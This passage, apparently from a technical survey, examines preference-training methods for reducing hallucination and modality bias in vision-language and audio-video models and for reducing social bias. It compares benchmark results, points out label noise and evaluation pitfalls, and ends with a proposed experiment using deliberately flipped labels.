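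MFPO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, damages only the part of the image that matters. It picks out keywords from the chosen response, uses a segmentation model to find the matching regions, and adds noise there. It also trains on easy examples before hard ones. The choice of region made a large difference on Object HalBench:

| Image pairs used in MFPO | Responses with an invented object |
|---|---|
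| None | 21.9% |
| Noise over the whole image | 21.7% |
| Noise on a random 20% of the image | 16.5% |
| Noise on the key regions | 13.4% |

Adding noise to the whole image worked hardly better than using no image pairs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model quickly learns to recognize such crude damage and then returns to learning from the text.

Image pairs can also be mislabeled, because an automatic rule labels the damaged image as the worse match for the answer. If a cropped image still shows the polar bear, the answer "white" fits it as well as it fits the original. In Jiang and colleagues' checks of 100 samples each, 86% of the keywords named important objects and the segmentation model found the right region over 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, roughly a quarter of the images have noise in the wrong place or, where the segmentation failed, across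 the whole image.

### Penalizing answers that don't need the image

Chen and Li's Language Bias Penalty (LBP) acts on the text-only probability itself. It adds this term to DPO with the anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LBP}} = -\log\sigma(-\beta B) = \log(1+e^{\beta B}).$$

$B$ is again the text-only gain of a response. The term pushes $B$ down with a strength proportional to $\sigma(\beta B)$, which starts at 0.5, approaches 1 as the text-only probability rises, and approaches 0 as that probability falls. LBP needs an extra calculation without the image, but no damaged images.

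The table compares these methods on LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The DPO and mDPO results on Silkie come from Wang and colleagues, the other mDPO results and the MFPO results from Jiang and colleagues, and the rest from Chen and Li. All columns except the rating are percentages.

| Method | Data | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, per response | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
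| DPO | Silkie | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| mDPO | Silkie | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |
| MFPO | Silkie | 2.67 | 46 | 14.7 | – | – |
| DPO | RLHF-V | 2.11 | 66 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 52.7 |
| DPO with anchor | RLHF-V | 2.42 | 54 | 15.8 | 25.9 | 53.6 |
| mDPO | RLHF-V | 2.42 | 56 | 29.3 | – | – |
| MFPO | RLHF-V | 2.69 | 49 | 13.4 | 22.5 | 55.7 |
| LBP | RLHF-V | 2.91 | 43 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 |

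LBP has the best MMHal-Bench results, but some of the differences between research groups come from how they trained their models. With nearly the same objective and data (DPO with an anchor on RLHF-V), Jiang and colleagues got 21.9% on Object HalBench and Chen and Li got 15.8%. LBP's one-point lead over MFPO therefore means little. In Chen and Li's own runs, the penalty lowered the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 54% to 43%, but only from 47% to 46% when they trained on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, another dataset.

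Plain DPO on RLHF-V has the lowest error rate on Object HalBench and the highest on MMHal-Bench. Chen and Li attribute this to the object-counting measure, on which a model can score well by repeating a few prominent objects. But plain DPO covers almost as many objects as LBP on AMBER, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

Their human evaluation suggests another one. Three annotators counted errors in descriptions of 100 photographs. They found 155 errors for the original model, 137 after DPO and 83 after LBP, in descriptions of nearly equal length. DPO reduced the number of invented objects, the only errors Object HalBench counts, but increased almost every other type of error, such as wrong colors, numbers and positions.

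The penalty helps most in long responses. On AMBER, 12.8% of 64-token responses contained an invented object after DPO and 11.7% after LBP. At 128 tokens, the rates were 24.6% and 19.4%. General ability seems to depend more on the anchor than on the penalty. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users, accuracy was 45.0% with plain DPO, 53.1% with the anchor and 53.3% with both.

### Separating sound from vision

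Models that take audio as well as video can also answer a question about one from the other, for example by reporting a bark because a dog is visible. Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026), in *MoD-DPO*, address this by changing the margin. Let $L$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For a question about the video, let $L_a$ be the same difference with damaged audio and $L_v$ with damaged video. Their formula can be rearranged as

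$$M = m + 0.02\,(L - L_a) - 0.05\,(L - L_v),$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin and the constants are their settings. The second term measures how much the audio helps the model prefer the chosen response, and the third how much the video does. Because training treats $L_a$ and $L_v$ as constants at each step, the added terms largely act by changing how much each pair counts. If the video adds 20 to $L$ at the start of training, $M$ falls to −1 and the weight of the pair rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If the audio adds 20 instead, the weight drops to 0.40. The model therefore learns most from pairs in which it already relies on the right input.

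Chaubey and colleagues built 18,112 preference pairs to reduce modality bias, mostly with audio and video from different files. The rejected response to a question about the video describes the audio, and vice versa. Their method raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average accuracy on AVHBench, a test of confusion between sound and vision, from 72.1% to 80.4%, while plain DPO on the same pairs reached 74.5%. Three-fifths of the gain came from questions about whether the sound and the picture belong together, which resemble the mismatched training files. As with image pairs, the damage had to be strong enough, and with only slight noise, accuracy was 72.7%, hardly above the model's accuracy before this training.

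MoD-DPO++, the version that produced these results, also subtracts from the margin a term for how strongly the text alone favors the chosen response. The term was meant to reduce language bias, but on the language dominance questions in a second benchmark, CMM, both scores rose by less than one point over the untrained model. This may be partly because of the term's sign. When the text favors the rejected response, subtracting the term raises the margin and gives the pair less weight, even though such pairs could teach the model to override its language bias.

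### Results on newer models

The closest thing to a replication of NaPO on a newer model failed. *EgoArgus* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that watch video from the user's point of view, applied NaPO's data recipe and loss to Qwen3.5-2B, and overall accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.9%. Accuracy rose slightly on questions whose answer was in the text, but fell when the model had to combine speech with the video, or when the user's speech contradicted the video or was off topic. This is a demanding test, because the training pairs used still images and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. It also doesn't show whether the loss or the data caused the drop. Still, if NaPO had taught the model a general habit of checking the image, it should have helped when speech contradicted the video.

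Preference training can also damage a model that its developers have already trained well. Chen and Li applied DPO and LBP to Qwen2.5-VL-3B using RLHF-V:

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, per response | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | 13.4% | 52.8% | 69.5% |
| DPO | 49% | 17.3% | 30.3% | 58.2% |
| LBP | 46% | 17.0% | 28.3% | 58.0% |

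LBP did slightly better than DPO on hallucination, but both made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks. Their large improvement on AMBER came with an 11-point loss of coverage, so part of the improvement came from the model mentioning less.

The direction of the bias can depend on input order. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave models conflicting evidence in text and images, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO to handle the conflict. Training reduced the model's reliance on the image in one input order and increased its reliance on the text in the other. A test that always presents the image and text in the same order would have detected only one of these effects.

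## Reducing social bias in language and vision-language models

Developers who train models to reduce social bias usually produce the worse response in each preference pair on purpose, as they do for modality bias. Their datasets differ in how the worse response is determined. For *BiasDPO*, Allam (2024) wrote fair and stereotyped answers by hand and generated more with GPT-4. For *GenderAlign*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. *BiasFilter* (2025) forms its pairs by ranking five models' answers by a bias score. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) used an LLM judge to determine which response was worse.

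| Dataset | Size | Chosen response | Rejected response | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasDPO | over 1,100 pairs | written to be fair | written to be biased | review of GPT-4's additions |
| GenderAlign | about 8,000 pairs | GPT-3.5, told to avoid bias | Llama-2-7B without preference training | three people |
| BiasFilter | 4,195 pairs | lowest bias score | highest bias score | GPT-4 |
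| Disability captions | 1,045 photographs | neutral caption | caption that the judge flags | two people, on 120 other responses |

GPT-4 was also one of the five models that generated BiasFilter's answers, so some of the answers it checked were its own. BiasFilter uses its pairs to reduce bias during generation, without retraining the model. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses DPO to train a model to rewrite sexist sentences without changing their meaning.

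### BiasDPO

Allam's preference pairs cover gender, race and religion. One prompt asks for the qualities of a moral person. The chosen answer lists honesty and compassion, and the rejected one lists Christian values and regular churchgoing. Some raters would dispute that label, but the paper reports no figure for rater agreement.

Allam trained the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 for five passes over the data. Allam compared four losses (DPO, IPO, SLiC and KTO) and further tested the IPO version, which had the highest accuracy on BBQ. The BBQ result therefore slightly overstates the model's performance, because Allam used the same benchmark to select it.

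| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy, all topics | 50% | 65% |
| BBQ accuracy, gender | 60% | 68% |
| BBQ accuracy, race | 77% | 87% |
| BBQ accuracy, religion | 54% | 69% |
| BOLD toxicity, gender | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| BOLD toxicity, race | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| BOLD toxicity, religion | 0.047 | 0.061 |

The text of the paper says that training improved every benchmark, but on BOLD, which tests free writing, toxicity rose for race and religion.

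The BBQ gain could come from the model answering "unknown" more often. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, so a model that always answers "unknown" scores 50%. A score of 65% could mean 100% on ambiguous questions and 30% on those with a clear answer, and the paper doesn't report the two halves separately. Some training pairs teach this answer directly. In one, the model has to choose "he" or "she" for a nurse, and the preferred response is that it can't be determined.

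The results by topic also suggest that the model learned a habit that applies across topics. Overall accuracy rose by 15 points, while accuracy on gender, race and religion rose by 8, 10 and 15. If the overall figure is an average over topics, accuracy on the other topics, such as age and disability, must have risen by more than 15 points on average, though few of the training pairs concern them.

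It is unclear how many of BiasDPO's labels are wrong. In Liu and Chu's test, GPT-4o classified 9% of the rejected answers as unbiased. But each of the 12 models tested had almost the same rate on BBQ as on BiasDPO, which is odd for such different material, so the rates are weak evidence about either dataset.

### When a model says "unknown" too often

In 2024, Liu and colleagues produced the same behavior using only prompts. They compared a standard prompt with a "self-debiasing" prompt, in which they told the model to remove its own bias. The table shows GPT-4o's multiple-choice results on BBQ.

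| Topic and prompt | Bias score, ambiguous questions | Accuracy, questions with a clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Age, standard | 0.308 | 98% |
| Age, self-debiasing | 0.000 | 57% |
| Age, Composite Prompting | 0.011 | 99% |
| Religion, standard | 0.085 | 78% |
| Religion, self-debiasing | 0.035 | 31% |
| Religion, Composite Prompting | 0.043 | 98% |

Self-debiasing eliminated the measured bias on age but lowered accuracy by 41 points. Liu and colleagues' Composite Prompting avoids this trade-off by having the model first decide whether the text contains the answer. It gives the model four worked examples of this step, but they closely resemble BBQ questions, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to other material. The method also failed with GPT-3.5, an older model. When GPT-3.5 wrote short answers, the method lowered its accuracy on clear questions about age from 91% to 61%.

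No preference labels were involved, so label noise can't explain the lost accuracy. A model could learn the same distinction from preference pairs if some pairs used questions with a clear answer and had "unknown" as the rejected response. An automatic rule that always treats "unknown" as the fairer answer would mislabel those pairs.

### GenderAlign and its fair rejected answers

For each GenderAlign pair, GPT-3.5 uses a short text about gender to generate a question a user might ask and an unbiased answer. Llama-2-7B, trained to follow instructions but not on preferences, then generates a second answer, which is always the rejected one.

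Three people checked the results and found 99.7% of the chosen answers free of gender bias, but only 50.4% of the rejected answers biased. They also agreed that the chosen answers were of higher quality. About half of the pairs therefore contain two unbiased answers, and training on them improves the model's writing rather than reducing its bias. Robust losses would help little because hardly any labels are reversed. A developer who wants the data to reduce bias would have to remove the pairs in which both answers are unbiased.

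In the older HH-RLHF dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that the chosen answer was itself gender-biased in 293 of the 3,154 pairs about gender bias, or 9%. A biased chosen answer doesn't always mean the label is wrong, since the rejected answer may be even worse.

To compare the datasets, they trained Llama-2 models with DPO on either GenderAlign or the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Three people then ranked the models' answers to 836 held-out GenderAlign questions by bias. The least biased of three answers got 3 points and the most biased got 1.

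| Model | Training data | Human ranking | BBQ accuracy | BBQ bias score, ambiguous (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none | 1.58 | 27.9% | 2.2 |
| 7B | HH-RLHF | 1.91 | 33.1% | 1.3 |
| 7B | GenderAlign | 2.51 | 30.7% | 0.3 |
| 13B | none | 1.64 | 39.0% | 2.5 |
| 13B | HH-RLHF | 2.01 | 40.4% | 3.3 |
| 13B | GenderAlign | 2.35 | 39.2% | 1.7 |

The human rankings are the best evidence here. GPT-3.5 wrote the chosen answers and was also one of the three LLM judges, but people preferred the GenderAlign models by an even wider margin than GPT-3.5 did. Still, people may find a well-written answer less biased than a clumsy one, and the training data differ in both writing quality and bias.

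The BBQ results for the 7B model mean little, because all three versions scored at or below the 33% accuracy expected from guessing among three options, and guessing also gives a bias score near zero. The 13B result is more useful, because the bias score fell by a third while accuracy stayed the same.

GenderAlign still ranked higher when Zhang and colleagues trained on 1,000 pairs from each source, matched for the types of bias they contain, so dataset size doesn't explain the difference. The mix of bias types also mattered. Choosing HH-RLHF pairs to match GenderAlign's mix raised the 7B model's human score from 0.81 to 1.30, compared with 2.22 for GenderAlign's own pairs.

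GenderAlign also modestly reduces bias in newer models. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) used it to train three Qwen and Llama 3 models. For the 7B Qwen model, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 10.0 to 6.3. When the model was given retrieved documents containing stereotypes, the score was 24.0 before training and 21.7 after, so the documents added far more bias than the training removed.

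### Captions of disabled people

Panda and colleagues tested how vision-language models describe a person when the prompt mentions a possible disability. They used 200 synthetic images, nine kinds of disability and 15 models. The disability appeared only in the prompt, so a faithful description should have changed little, but many models speculated. Gemma-3-4B did so in 94% of responses, in one case interpreting a woman's upright posture as a way of coping with poor sight. GPT-4o speculated in only 3%, but in 42% it partly or wholly declined to describe the person.

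To reduce this, they selected 1,045 COCO photographs that each show one person and generated two captions for each photograph, one neutral and one that took a disability into account. Qwen2.5-72B compared the captions. If it found speculation, stereotyping or pity in the caption that took the disability into account, that caption became the rejected response and the neutral one became the chosen response. They then trained InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B with DPO.

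The paper describes the DPO results in words. DPO beat prompting, substantially reduced speculation, and eliminated stereotyping and pity. But stereotyping and pity were already rare, at no more than about 2% of responses from either model, and a prompt asking for a factual, neutral description eliminated them too. The same prompt cut speculation from 25% to 2% for InternVL and from 31% to 5% for Qwen. If the DPO test was similar, training could improve on a sentence in the prompt by only a few percentage points.

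The same judge built the preference pairs and scored the results, so a model could score well by learning the judge's mistakes. Two people checked the judge on 120 responses, all about impaired vision, and it matched their verdicts on speculation 90% of the time. The abstract refers to annotators with lived experience of disability, but the appendix describes one annotator who had worked with accessibility technology and one sighted language researcher.

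Even at that accuracy, many pairs may have wrong labels, because only flagged captions enter the data. If 30% of captions contain speculation and the judge errs on 10% of captions both with and without it, the judge flags 34% of all captions, and about a fifth of those flags are false.

Some errors are likely to be systematic. The judge is not given the photograph, so its only source of facts is the neutral caption. If the second caption mentions a visible white cane that the neutral caption left out, the judge may label the mention as speculation, and training then discourages the model from mentioning canes. Panda and colleagues, however, hold that a description should include a disability that is visible and relevant.

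A model can also pass by not mentioning the disability. In one of their examples, Phi-4's description covered a man's suit and posture but not impaired vision, and it received no flags. This omission is right when the image shows no disability, but the scores don't show whether a trained model would also omit a visible one. Testing this would require photographs with wheelchairs, canes or hearing aids, and a measure of how often the captions mention them.

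Other work on social bias in vision-language models mostly does not use preference training. According to *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026), the few methods for these models adjust output probabilities or steer the model as it generates text, with inconsistent results. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) reports larger gains from a method that uses versions of the input in which an attribute such as gender has been changed. The method cut gender bias about occupations by 61% on one benchmark and racial stereotyping by 48% on another. Because such methods need no preference labels, they are a useful comparison for methods that rely on them.

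### One label or several

The four datasets give each pair a single label, although people differ about what counts as biased. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate a model's responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. About three people rated each response, and their scores differed at least slightly in 85% of cases. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did.

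The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the results:

| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use only the first rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries information. However, averaging the ratings into one label did about as well as keeping every rating, so the experiment is evidence against majority votes and consensus filters but not against using a single label. Consensus filtering may also have done worse partly because it left less training data, since raters were unanimous on only about 260 of the 1,761 responses.

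Training separate models for different groups had a smaller effect. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. One reason may be that people also disagree within each group, so separating the two groups would leave most of the disagreement in place. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1, agreement was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men.

Comparing groups of raters by a judge model's score can also mislead. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings. A developer who chose raters by that score would drop the Black participants because GPT-4o-mini applies a different standard than they do. The experiments measured only toxicity and emotional awareness, although participants also rated stereotyping.

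The case for using one label across all groups, rather than a separate label for each, is strongest where a rule should protect everyone. A model trained for people who see nothing wrong with a stereotype would repeat it to them and harm others. A single label also makes better use of the data, because dividing the same ratings equally among four groups doubles the sampling error in each, and combined groups such as older Black women may have too few raters to train on.

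Following the majority when raters disagree can disadvantage minorities. Suppose 20% of raters object to a phrase, most of them from the group it describes. If three random raters vote on each pair of responses, the objectors win only about 10% of the time, so voting halves the share of labels that reflect their view. Training with absolute error, which also follows the majority, would then remove their view completely.

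A third option is to train the model to match the spread of opinion. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) does this with survey data that show how people's values vary on each question, and notes that few other papers attempt it. This suits questions of opinion but works badly for stereotypes, because a model that matched the raters in the example would use the phrase 80% of the time. Developers can instead train one model and keep the ratings separate by group to check whose objections the combined label overrides.

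### A test with known flips

No known study has compared plain DPO with a robust loss or a filter when training on social-bias pairs with a known share of flipped labels. Allam compared several losses, but only on the original labels.

GenderAlign would suit such an experiment. People would first judge its pairs for bias alone, with ties allowed, and keep the roughly 4,000 in which only the rejected answer is biased. Researchers would then train on five versions of the labels:

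- the checked labels, without flips
- 20% flipped at random
- 40% flipped at random
- 20% flipped, all on one topic that makes up a quarter of the pairs
- 20% flipped, all on pairs whose fair answer is shorter

On each version they would compare DPO, rDPO with the true flip rate, absolute error, removing pairs by a majority vote of reward models, and removing the same number of pairs at random. With five random seeds, that makes 125 short training runs. The outcomes should include both halves of BBQ, written answers, and ratings for each topic by people who took no part in the labelling.

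In the fourth version, 80% of the labels on the chosen topic are wrong, so rDPO and absolute error should strengthen the stereotype on that topic unless what the model learns about fairness on other topics carries over. A second round could mix the 4,000 pairs into 100,000 general ones and measure how many of the 4,000 a filter deletes.
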